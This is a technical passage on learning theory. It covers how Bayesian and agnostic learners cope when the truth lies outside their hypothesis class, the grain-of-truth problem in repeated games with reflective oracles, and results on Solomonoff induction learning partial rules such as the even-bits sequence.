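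The protection disappears once the class also includes environments that respond to actions. In another of Matolcsi's examples, some observations bring extra reward, and the observations so far spell out a message in Morse code saying that if the agent plays Y until a certain turn, a long run of rewarding observations will follow. The agent complies, the promised reward never comes, and a new message contains an apology and a bigger promise for a later date. Under a suitable prior, the only hypotheses that made such messages at all likely are those on which the latest promise is true, so the agent complies again, and keeps complying for a substantial part of its life. This happens even though none of the hypotheses involves irreversible harm and the class is learnable. However, the prior has to be chosen to produce this result, and Matolcsi doubts that an agent whose prior favours simple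 programs would be so easy to fool.

### Why the truth is likely to be missing

The no-free-lunch theorems show why a learner must exclude some environments, as a simple classification example illustrates. Suppose a learner must label each point of a finite set 0 or 1, has seen the labels of half the points, and regards every labelling as possible. Whatever method it uses, it gets half of the unseen labels wrong on average over all labellings. So for at least one labelling, it must expect to get at least a quarter of all the points wrong, even though some rule labels every point correctly. The theorems do not show, however, that the true environment is among those a smaller class excludes.

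*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Kosoy posted in 2020, gives a computational reason to expect a Bayesian learner's hypotheses to omit the truth. The learner has to compute the probability that each of its hypotheses gives to each observation, so running it takes at least as much computation as running its most demanding hypothesis. But the world contains the learner's own hardware along with everything else, perhaps including agents more powerful than the learner. An exact simulation of the world would therefore take more computation than the learner does, so it cannot be one of the learner's hypotheses. In an interview that Gelb quotes, Kosoy describes Bayesian agents as having a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. They give this false claim a probability of 1, and no evidence can lower it.

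An environment can run the learner's own mixture and always output the observation to which the mixture assigns the lowest probability. No hypothesis in the class predicts the resulting sequence well, even though generating it takes barely more computation than running the learner. Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Agents that try to predict one another can also fall outside one another's hypothesis classes.

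The argument applies only to exact descriptions. A model that takes little compute may still be accurate enough for every purpose the agent has, and engineers routinely rely on such models. But the guarantee assumes that the truth is in the hypothesis class. When it isn't, the learner needs some other reason to trust its forecasts.

A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether it matters at all how hard individual hypotheses are to compute. Suppose a learner sees graphs, each labelled with a whole number, and has two hypotheses: the label is the size of the graph's largest clique (a set of points that are all joined to one another), or it is the size of the largest independent set (a set of points, no two of which are joined). Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner can't expect to evaluate either hypothesis on large graphs. But if the learner can choose which graphs to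 have labelled, it can pick one with $n$ points, all joined. The label is $n$ under the clique hypothesis and 1 under the other, so this one label shows which hypothesis is true. The reader concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole class.

Another commenter agreed, but thought the point didn't matter much. Outside contrived cases, a class is rarely feasible to learn if it contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. A class that included an exact description of the universe would have to be extremely broad if people were to write it down without already knowing most of what the learner is supposed to find out.

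The reader's example does show that a hypothesis can take too much computation to evaluate and still be identifiable. This matters less for an agent that must use what it has learned, since a learner that knows the labels are clique sizes still cannot compute the label of the next large graph. The commenter's claim that only contrived classes behave this way is a judgement offered without proof. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) gives it some indirect support. Earlier work had found classes that are learnable in principle but not by any computable learner, and all of them depended on an arbitrary numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every natural class that is learnable is learnable by a computable method. However, that result is about what computers can do in principle, while the dispute under Gelb's post is about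 what they can do with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Competing with the best available strategy

Learning theorists' standard response to non-realizability is to prove *agnostic* guarantees, which require no assumptions about the environment and ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best member of some comparison class. The surviving log-loss bound is one such guarantee, and others cover rewards.

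In the exponential-weights method, a learner picks a strategy at random each round, with more weight on those that have guessed correctly more often so far. With $K$ strategies and $T$ rounds, its expected number of correct guesses falls short of the best strategy's by at most $\sqrt{(T \ln K)/2}$, whatever the sequence. If the two strategies are "always heads" and "always tails", the shortfall over 10,000 tosses is at most 59. Each strategy is right 5,000 times on the alternating coin, so the learner can expect at least 4,941 correct guesses, compared with 2,500 for the Bayesian who backs the likelier face. But the sequence is perfectly predictable, and this guarantee is only about half of what it would be if the learner's strategies included one that alternates correctly.

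A learner that assumes nothing has a weaker guarantee, even in this easy setting. If one of 1,000 strategies is never wrong, a learner can follow the majority of those that have made no mistakes. Each error eliminates at least half of them, so the learner errs fewer than ten times. Without the assumption that one strategy is never wrong, the bound for 10,000 rounds allows about 186 more errors than the best strategy makes.

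Learning can also become computationally harder when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. A linear threshold function sorts points into two groups according to which side of a plane they lie on. A learner can efficiently find a plane that separates the examples perfectly if one exists, but otherwise finding the plane with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Course notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago show this by a reduction from the independent-set problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, report that many natural supervised learning problems are easy in the realizable case and intractable in the agnostic one.

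The best result on long-run Bayesian forecasting that Appel and Kosoy could find for their 2020 post was by Cosma Shalizi. Shalizi showed in 2009 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy from the truth per observation, even if none of them is true. The result relies on ergodicity assumptions about the true environment, which require, roughly, that averages over one long record converge. In the doubling runs, the share of heads keeps swinging between one-third and two-thirds, so there is no single best bias on which the posterior could concentrate.

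Agnostic guarantees weaken further when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. Suppose it can pull any of infinitely many levers, numbered from 0 to 1, each with a fixed reward. If the reward is a quadratic function of the lever's number, pulling three different levers determines the function and hence the best lever. If the reward may be any function, one lever may give a reward of 1 and the rest 0, and no finite number of pulls is guaranteed to find it. Finite classes are manageable only if they are small. Kosoy and Pathak note that the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, so a learner with a million policies needs many millions of rounds before the regret per round becomes small.

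In reinforcement learning, where an action can change everything that follows, the agnostic problem has been described as usually intractable even with unlimited computing power, because the learner would need too much data. For example, an environment might give a reward only if the agent enters one particular string of 30 binary actions, and reset after each attempt. There are about a billion such strings, and a failed attempt rules out only one. An agnostic guarantee that compares the agent with the policies that enter each string must hold in every environment, including this one.

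Without fresh starts, the guarantee can be impossible. Matolcsi describes two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, X leads to the highest reward forever and Y to the lowest, and in the other the reverse holds. No learner can come close to the best achievable reward in both. Infra-Bayesianism does not solve this problem, and its learning results, like the classical ones, have to exclude such traps. For non-realizability itself, Appel and Kosoy propose assuming less than a Bayesian does but more than an agnostic learner does. They allow the environment to be too complex to describe, but assume it has some properties that are easy to compute and that the agent can exploit.

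## The grain-of-truth problem: agents that must predict each other

An environment can also be hard for an agent to describe because it contains a second agent that is trying to describe the first. Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly and see each other's moves. Each has a prior over the policies the other might follow, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses a *best response*, a policy with the highest expected total reward under those beliefs, with later rewards counting for less. Bob's policy is the unknown part of Alice's environment. Her setting is realizable if her hypothesis class contains the policy Bob follows, but Bob chooses that policy based on what he expects her to do.

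### Bayesian players with a grain of truth

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by switching while the others keep theirs. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) proved that Bayesian players end up close to such an equilibrium if each gives positive prior probability to the policies the others actually follow. The players need to know their own payoffs but don't need to know one another's.

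The grain of truth lets Kalai and Lehrer apply the theorem on merging of opinions, so each player's forecast of the rest of the game becomes accurate. Each player then maximizes against an accurate forecast, which is nearly what an equilibrium requires. It falls short because Alice may stay wrong about how Bob would react to a move she never makes. Kalai and Lehrer showed that, even so, some equilibrium or near-equilibrium produces almost the same course of play.

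In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a class with a grain of truth is easy to find. In each round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. For every round number $t$, including infinity, let the class contain the policy that cooperates until round $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Once someone has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to decide when to stop cooperating. The best response is therefore always in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or eventually start defecting and never stop.

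Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example breaks if the class also includes tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. An agent that has already defected may then find it worthwhile to cooperate again, unprompted, in case its opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no policy in the enlarged class does that.

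### Why the best response leaves the class

The economist John Nachbar showed that this is the usual situation. His example in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996) is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. Alice wins the round if the faces match, and otherwise Bob wins. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with even odds in every round.

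Suppose each player thinks the other is following one of three policies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss every round. Alice gives each a probability of 1/3. If Bob shows heads in the first round, her probabilities become 2/3 for always heads, 0 for always tails and 1/3 for the coin, so she expects heads again with probability 5/6. One best response for her is to show, from the second round on, whatever Bob showed in the first. Similarly, one best response for Bob is to show, from the second round on, the opposite of what Alice showed in the first. Neither of these policies is among the three that the players consider possible.

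Suppose both show heads in the first round, which Alice wins. In every later round she shows heads, he shows tails, and she loses. Bob's tails in the second round rules out both constant policies, so Alice becomes certain that he is tossing a fair coin. Under that belief heads and tails are equally good, so she has no reason to change. The winner of the first round loses every later round, whichever face each player shows first.

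The learner who used Laplace's rule of succession has the same trouble when it plays against another learner of the same type. In matching pennies, two such players, each convinced that the other is a coin of fixed bias, both come to believe that the other is equally likely to play heads or tails, although typically neither randomizes at all. Nachbar remarks in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) that it is as though each player were certain of being the more sophisticated of the two.

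Enlarging the class is a natural remedy, but it can't include every policy, because no prediction method works against all of them. For any rule that forecasts Bob's next move from the history so far, Bob could have a policy of showing heads whenever the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 or less, and tails otherwise. The rule's probability is then off by at least 1/2 in every round. This is a *diagonal argument*, like the one used against a Bayesian mixture in the last section.

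Let the class $H$ therefore contain every deterministic policy that a computer program can carry out. There are only countably many programs, so Alice can give each policy a positive weight. Suppose for simplicity that she cares only about the next round, so she shows the face she thinks Bob is more likely to show. Could her own policy be in $H$?

If a program could carry out Alice's policy, Bob could run it on the history so far and show the opposite face. His program would need only one more line of code, so his policy would also be in $H$, with some weight $w$ in her prior. Alice would lose every round, so each time she would give Bob's actual move a probability of at most 1/2 and incur a log loss of at least ln 2. But her total log loss against a deterministic policy of weight $w$ cannot exceed ln(1/*w*). If $w$ were one in a million, she could lose at most 19 rounds. So no program can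 carry out Alice's policy. If Bob reasons in the same way, his policy is outside $H$ as well, and neither player has a grain of truth about the other.

Adding Alice's policy to the class doesn't solve the problem if the class also contains simple variants of that policy, such as the one that always does the opposite, because the best response to the larger class is then even more complicated. Nachbar's theorem generalizes this. He assumes that the class treats the two players alike, that relabelling the actions of a policy in the class gives another policy in the class, and that for every randomizing policy the class also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the first might take. Under these assumptions, no prior lets a player both learn to predict every policy in the class and find a best response inside it. This holds in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination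 games however patient the players are. It holds in other games if the players are impatient enough and neither has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives against every move. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is such an action. Nachbar's later paper extends the result to players who randomize and only approximately maximize.

The theorem shows that caution about the opponent does not ensure that Bayesian players reach equilibrium, not that they must fail to. Its learning requirement may also be stronger than necessary. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that convergence requires players to learn to predict only optimal play, not every policy in the class. With this weaker requirement, he finds that Bayesian learning is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination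 games. This limits the result, since a player who expects a rational opponent has no need to predict foolish ones. But Alice then has to know in advance which policies could be optimal for Bob, which assumes some of the mutual knowledge that learning was supposed to supply.

### Reflective oracles

Another way around the problem is to give both players access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), credits the idea to Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, who built on ideas from Paul Christiano. Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares also applied it to sequence prediction.

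A query consists of a program $T$, which may toss coins, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. Write $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ for the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it has access to the oracle $O$, and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 1,$$

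$$\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p) = 0.$$

If a program outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer either way or at random.

This freedom at the boundary defeats the diagonal argument. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let $q$ be the probability of a yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, then $1-q$ would be above 1/2 and the first condition would require $q = 1$. If $q$ were above 1/2, the second would require $q = 0$. Only $q = 1/2$ is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle is free to randomize. This is in effect the equilibrium of a game of matching pennies between the program and the oracle. If the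 threshold in the question is 0.7 instead, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.3$.

Programs that can run forever need separate treatment. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes at thresholds below 0.3 and no at thresholds above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. Another program can query different thresholds to find where the answers change, and use that point as the probability of 1. The oracle thus divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, which turns every program into a complete model.

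Leike and colleagues' hypothesis class consists of all environments that programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle can produce, completed in this way. A Bayesian mixture of ordinary computable environments is generally not computable, because no program can determine which other programs always produce an output. The oracle removes this obstacle, so a program with access to it can weight every environment in the class by its prior and compute the mixture's predictions. The mixture is therefore itself a member of the class.

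The agent must also act on these predictions. It can approximate the expected reward of each action as closely as it likes, but no finite approximation will establish that two actions are exactly equal. Leike and colleagues use the oracle again here. For actions $a$ and $b$ with values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1, they construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(a) - V(b) + 1\bigr),$$

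and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent takes $a$. If $b$ is better, the oracle must answer no and the agent takes $b$. If the two are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the answer may be random, but then both actions are optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, and so are environments that contain agents following such policies. Each agent has a grain of truth about others as powerful as itself.

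The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating one assumption, that each randomizing policy has a deterministic counterpart in the class. For example, given a numbered list of all programs that use the oracle, one policy queries the oracle about program $t$ in round $t$ and plays the opposite. If program $t$ is deterministic, the policy is certain to differ from it in that round, so no deterministic policy in the class is its counterpart. A rule such as "play heads wherever the original policy randomizes" is harder to carry out here because a program that uses the oracle cannot in general determine whether it has reached an exact tie. Nachbar had reason to think the assumption mild, since such a rule seems simpler than randomizing. A deterministic best response still exists, but it is usually outside the class.

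Reflective oracles are not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's answers, though it cannot determine how close its current guess is. Their algorithm fixes approximate answers to the first $k$ queries, checks in finite time that these are consistent with one another, extends them to the next query, and backtracks when it cannot extend them further.

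### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that the players know which game they are in. If they don't, even a grain of truth may not be enough for them to reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who do not know the rules. Alice repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads, so she wins two-thirds of the rounds. Bob could win every round by showing the opposite of her pattern. But each player's prior makes it very likely that any departure from their current policy brings a reward of 0 forever, so neither ever tries one, and they never reach equilibrium even though both priors contain the truth.

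Leike and colleagues' solution is *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. It therefore explores more than a Bayes-optimal agent. If all the players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is within any given margin of a best response tends to 1.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, 2024) reports that Leike and Taylor's 2016 work concentrated on Thompson sampling and did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The 2024 paper fills this gap by constructing a policy inside the class that dominates every other policy in it, in the sense that a mixture dominates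 its components. A player can use this policy as a model of an unknown opponent. Bayesian players with these beliefs then satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and in matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails with nearly even odds.

Wyeth and colleagues also prove that some limit-computable policies based on Thompson sampling approach equilibrium in every computable game. The game can be a single endless sequence of moves and observations instead of repeated rounds, and the players need not know its rules or even that other players exist.

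All of this requires every player to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it "hard to see" how to justify that assumption. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption matters because there are many reflective oracles, and each gives rise to only a countable class of policies. There are uncountably many probability distributions over sequences, and Wyeth and colleagues note that each is computable with some reflective oracle. So whatever oracle Alice has, Bob could have one that lets him follow a policy outside her class. A common oracle also settles in advance how the players' beliefs about each other fit together. Nachbar had argued that players who both predict and optimize must be partly coordinated before play begins, and a shared oracle seems to be a very general way of coordinating them.

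### Solved or open?

Leike and colleagues call their construction a "formal and general solution" to the grain-of-truth problem, and Wyeth and colleagues use the same words for their own version. They define the problem as finding a fairly large class of policies in which a Bayesian whose prior ranges over the class can always find a best response. Marcus Hutter had listed it among the open questions of his field in 2009. The class built from a reflective oracle meets this definition because it contains every computable policy and, for a wide range of priors over the class, a best response.

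In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak nevertheless described the problem as open, despite "some recent progress using reflective oracles". They begin with Alice and Bob in a known game, each assuming that the other's policy lies in a class $H$, and ask whether both can achieve low regret at once. Solving the problem, in their sense, means finding a "general and natural class" that contains its own learner. They do not dispute the theorems about oracles, so the disagreement is over what counts as natural. Their introduction gives no test for naturalness, but the learners' reliance on a shared oracle is an obvious reason for doubt. Another is that a limit-computable learner cannot determine how good its current approximation is, and the convergence theorems do not bound its regret after a given number of rounds. The 2016 and 2024 results therefore answer whether such a class can exist, but they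 do not provide one for two learners that run on ordinary computers and share only the game.

This strengthens the case that an agent needs hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Unlike the earlier argument for non-realizability, that the world is larger than the learner, this one does not suggest that a big enough computer would solve the problem. Nachbar's players can already calculate without limit, and in a game like matching pennies more power does not help if both players get it. As Kosoy and Pathak put it, realizability requires the agent to be more expressive than its environment, and two agents cannot each be more expressive than the other.

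The problem does not strictly require partial hypotheses, however. Reflective oracles restore realizability with complete models and ordinary priors, so anyone willing to assume a common oracle does not need sets of distributions here. Kosoy and Pathak give up complete models instead. For example, Alice might believe only that Bob shows heads with probability at least 0.6 in every round, whatever has happened before. This can be true even if she could not represent his full policy, and if it is true, she can expect to win at least 60% of the rounds by always showing heads. Her prior set is the set of all distributions over Bob's moves that satisfy the constraint, and she does not need a view about how he chooses among them.

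## Learning a rule that covers only part of a sequence

Alice's belief about Bob restricts his moves without describing his policy. We can use a simpler example to test whether a Bayesian needs sets of distributions to learn a partial rule like this. Suppose each even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11 …. The odd-numbered bits are arbitrary, and perhaps no program could generate them. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) remarks that any child would soon predict the even bits correctly. It is less obvious that a predictor with a single prior over complete models would do so.

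Many practical tasks have this form. For example, a program that learns to read handwriting sees an image of a character, guesses the letter and is then told the answer. The letter may depend on the image in a fairly simple way even if no simple distribution, or no computable one, describes which images arrive.

### A mixture can contain the rule and fail to learn it

The guarantees for Bayesian learners do not ensure that a learner will pick up a rule covering only part of a sequence, because the true sequence may lie outside the hypothesis class. Giving positive weight to a hypothesis that predicts the even bits correctly is not enough either. The comments on *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* (cousin_it, 2018) contain a simple counterexample. Under hypothesis A, every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. Under hypothesis B, every odd bit is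 0 and the even bits are fair coin tosses. Each has prior probability 1/2, and the actual sequence is all zeros.

After the first 0, the probability of A falls to 1/3, because A gave that 0 only a 1/2 chance. The mixture therefore gives the second bit a 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 chance of being 0. When the second 0 arrives, the two hypotheses return to equal probability and the cycle repeats. A predicts every even bit perfectly, but the mixture's forecast for those bits stays at 2/3 forever, because each even bit only restores the probability that A lost on the previous odd bit.

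A larger class can even make predictions worse. Scott Garrabrant, replying to cousin_it, imagined a sequence whose even bits are all 1 and a new hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. If the other hypotheses assign each odd bit a probability of 1/2, four of these bits multiply the new hypothesis's odds by 16. It can then give the next even bit a 90% chance of being 0, which divides its odds by only about 10, and repeat this indefinitely. Garrabrant concluded that if a Bayesian mixture does learn partial rules, it must do so because the class is closed under certain ways of building new hypotheses from old ones.

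### Solomonoff induction and the even bits

The natural candidate for such a class contains every predictor that a program can implement. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of these predictors that weights each $k$-bit program by about $2^{-k}$, so simpler predictors count for more. If a computable distribution generates the sequence, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

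The usual version of the mixture, written $M$, has to include programs that stop producing output, a complication that *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) traces to Putnam's diagonal argument. Including them makes $M$ a *semimeasure*, meaning that its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. The remainder is the probability that no further bit comes. *Normalization* rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $M$ gives 0 a probability of 0.3 and 1 a probability of 0.1, the normalized values are 0.75 and 0.25.

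Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the even bits as an unsolved case. In 2011, Lattimore and colleagues found that whether the even bits can be learned depends on normalization, which makes no difference to most other results in the field.

Without normalization, $M$ can fail to learn the rule. The proof first constructs a string after which $M$ gives almost no probability to further output. For a chosen number $n$, an algorithm computes ever better approximations of $M$ from below. Whenever the value for the string extended by one bit exceeds $2^{-n}$, the algorithm appends the opposite bit. Each step discards more than $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so the string must stop growing, and then neither extension has a probability above $2^{-n}$. But $n$ determines the string, so the string has a short description and $M$ gives it a probability of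 at least roughly $1/n^2$. For $n = 30$, ignoring constant factors, $M$ gives a probability of about two in a million that any bit follows. Joining suitable strings of this kind and writing every bit twice produces a sequence that obeys the rule, but on which $M$'s probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

Despite this failure, $M$ does not come to favour the wrong bit, and its probability for the right bit stays above some positive constant. That probability does not reach 1 because $M$ assigns some probability to the sequence ending.

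The normalized predictor does converge to the right even bits. The same is true of the bits fixed by any computable rule that, for every history, either fixes the next bit or leaves it open. The proof considers the programs whose output agrees with the sequence so far and then breaks the rule. Because the rule is computable, another program can run each of these programs and stop the output at the first violation. The combined program then specifies one finite string exactly, including where it ends, which is harder than producing some longer sequence that begins with that string.

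Let $m(x)$ be the total weight of programs that print exactly $x$ and halt, and let $M(x)$ be the total weight of programs whose output begins with $x$. If $x$ is the sequence up to and including the correct bit, the normalized probability of the wrong bit is at most a constant times $m(x)/M(x)$. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky showed in 2010 that this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence.

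Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to rules that give only a probability for the next bit. They also gave no rate of convergence, but thought the total error over all the bits the rule fixes might be at most proportional to the length of the rule's shortest program.

### How fast the errors shrink

The 2010 result was never published. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they could find no public version of the proof. It did circulate privately, since Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, thank Miller for a copy. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have now made it unnecessary for this purpose. Let $e_n$ be the normalized probability of the wrong bit at position $n$, and suppose a $k$-bit program can decide whether a string obeys the rule.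 They prove that, over all positions the rule fixes,

$$\sum_n e_n^2 \;\le\; O(k^4\, 4^k).$$

A sum of squares can be finite only if the errors tend to zero, so the 2011 convergence theorem follows.

The errors themselves need not have a bounded sum. For some rules, including the simple even-bits rule, the total error is at least of order $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$ on arbitrarily long strings, where $N$ is the length of the string. This rules out the bound that Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on behave similarly, since their sum grows slowly without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64.

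Bauwens and Kuznetsov's proof, which uses a game on the tree of all finite strings, explains the resemblance. One player places weights on strings, up to a total of 1. The weight on a string represents programs that obey the rule up to that point and then break it. The opponent sends a total flow of at most 1 from the root down the branches. The flow along a branch represents the probability that the sequence continues that way. Neither player can take back weight or flow. The ratio of weight to flow at a string corresponds to the error there.

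Suppose the opponent wants to prevent $C$ strings on one branch from all having a ratio above $1/C$. Whenever all $C$ ratios exceed $1/C$, the opponent sends enough extra flow down the branch to bring one of them back to $1/C$. An extra flow of $\delta$ offsets $\delta/C$ of weight at each of the $C$ strings, or $\delta$ in all. The total weight is 1, so the opponent never runs out of flow. An error above 1/10 can then occur fewer than ten times on a branch, and one above 1/100 fewer than a hundred times. The bounds are slightly weaker when the opponent guards against every threshold at once, but the squares of the errors still have a finite sum. Andreev and Kumok had already found a strategy for the first player that makes the sum of the errors themselves diverge.

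The factor $4^k$ appears because $M$ dominates the opponent's flow only by a factor of about $2^{-k}$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for all rules. They prove one for classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, where the sum of squares is at most of order $k^3 (\log k)^4$. For a 20-bit program, $4^k$ is about a trillion and $k^3$ is 8,000. They get the better bound by grouping the possible classifiers by majority vote, much as the earlier learner followed the majority of its error-free strategies.

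A predictor can do better still if it takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its total error is then at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI models its environment this way, with its own actions as the inputs. But this predictor must be told in advance which bits are inputs, whereas the normalized mixture can learn which bits follow a rule.

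### A hypothesis that copies the predictor

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, gets a similarly strong bound for a predictor that forecasts every bit, and also covers rules that give only probabilities. Kusum uses the hypothesis class that Wyeth and colleagues built from a reflective oracle for games. The predictor $\xi$ dominates every hypothesis in the class by a factor that depends on the hypothesis's description length.

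A program with the oracle can compute $\xi$'s forecasts to any desired accuracy, whereas $M$'s forecasts are only limit-computable. The program can therefore revise some of $\xi$'s forecasts and keep the rest, which defines a new complete model that is also in the class. This is the closure that Garrabrant had in mind.

Kusum represents a partial rule by an interval $[l(\sigma), u(\sigma)]$ for each history $\sigma$. The probability that the next bit is 1 must lie in this interval, and a program must be able to compute the interval. For the even-bits rule, the interval is $[0,1]$ before an odd bit, which excludes nothing, and the single point 0 or 1 before an even bit. If 1 stands for heads, Alice's belief about Bob is the interval $[0.6, 1]$ after every history.

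The proof compares $\xi$ with a hypothesis $\nu$ that corrects it only where it breaks the rule:

$$\nu(1 \mid \sigma) = \max\{\,l(\sigma),\; \min\{\xi(1 \mid \sigma),\, u(\sigma)\}\,\}.$$

If $\xi$'s forecast lies in the interval, $\nu$ copies it. Otherwise, $\nu$ uses the nearest endpoint. In the example with hypotheses A and B, a hypothesis built this way for the even bits would give each 0 in an odd position a probability of 3/4, as the mixture does, and each 0 in an even position a probability of 1, compared with the mixture's 2/3. Its likelihood relative to the mixture would grow by half with every pair of bits. This growth cannot continue indefinitely if the mixture gives such a corrected copy of itself a positive weight.

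Since a short program can build $\nu$ from $\xi$ and the rule, the dominance inequality gives, on every sequence,

$$\sum_{t \le n} \ln \frac{\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the intervals, $x_{<t}$ is the history before bit $t$, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule.

For the even-bits rule, the odd bits contribute nothing to this sum, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign them the same probabilities. Each even bit contributes $\xi$'s log loss, which is at least the probability $\xi$ gave to the wrong bit. With the oracle, the total error on the even bits is therefore at most $(K + C)\ln 2$ however the odd bits arise, which is the kind of bound that fails for $M$.

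Rules with probabilities require one more step. Suppose Alice's forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 when the interval is $[0.6, 1]$, so that $\nu$ gives it 0.6. If the true chance is 0.6, the expected log loss of $\nu$ is lower by 0.020. If the true chance is 0.7, the advantage is 0.061. In general, when the forecast is a distance $d$ outside the interval and the true probability is inside it, the expected advantage is at least $2d^2$. Since the total advantage is limited, Kusum obtains

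$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Bigr] \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2$$

for every process $\mu$ that obeys the rule. With probability 1, the forecasts approach the permitted intervals. If $K + C$ were 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside their interval would be at most about 3,470.

The process $\mu$ need not be computable, even with the oracle. If Bob has a different oracle from Alice's, his policy may lie outside her class, but her forecasts will still approach $[0.6, 1]$ if he obeys the rule. Kusum thus answers the 2011 question about probabilistic rules for this predictor, but not for the ordinary Solomonoff mixture. Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers more general convex sets, but it uses a forecaster designed for the purpose.

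### Relations between future bits and calibration

In 2018, Kosoy pointed out in reply to cousin_it that the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues did not cover relations between future bits. For example, if a rule makes two future bits equal, the predictor should give them the same probability before seeing either.

An appendix to Kusum's paper covers such relations for the oracle-based predictor if they concern only the next $m$ bits, for a fixed $m$. Here the rule restricts the probability of some event, such as "the next two bits are equal", to an interval. The proof divides the sequence into blocks of $m$ bits and uses a separate comparison hypothesis for each of the $m$ places where the first block could start, so the bound is roughly $m$ times as large. If the rule requires two of these bits to be equal, the predictor's probability that they differ tends to zero, and so does the gap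 between its separate forecasts for them. The theorem doesn't cover relations between bits that can be arbitrarily far apart.

Kusum also shows that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, including on bits that follow no rule. For example, among the occasions when $\xi$ gives 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of 1s eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range, provided such forecasts keep occurring. The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range. The proof again uses modified copies of the predictor. If the forecasts in some range were persistently too low, a copy that raised them slightly would gain without limit, which would contradict dominance.

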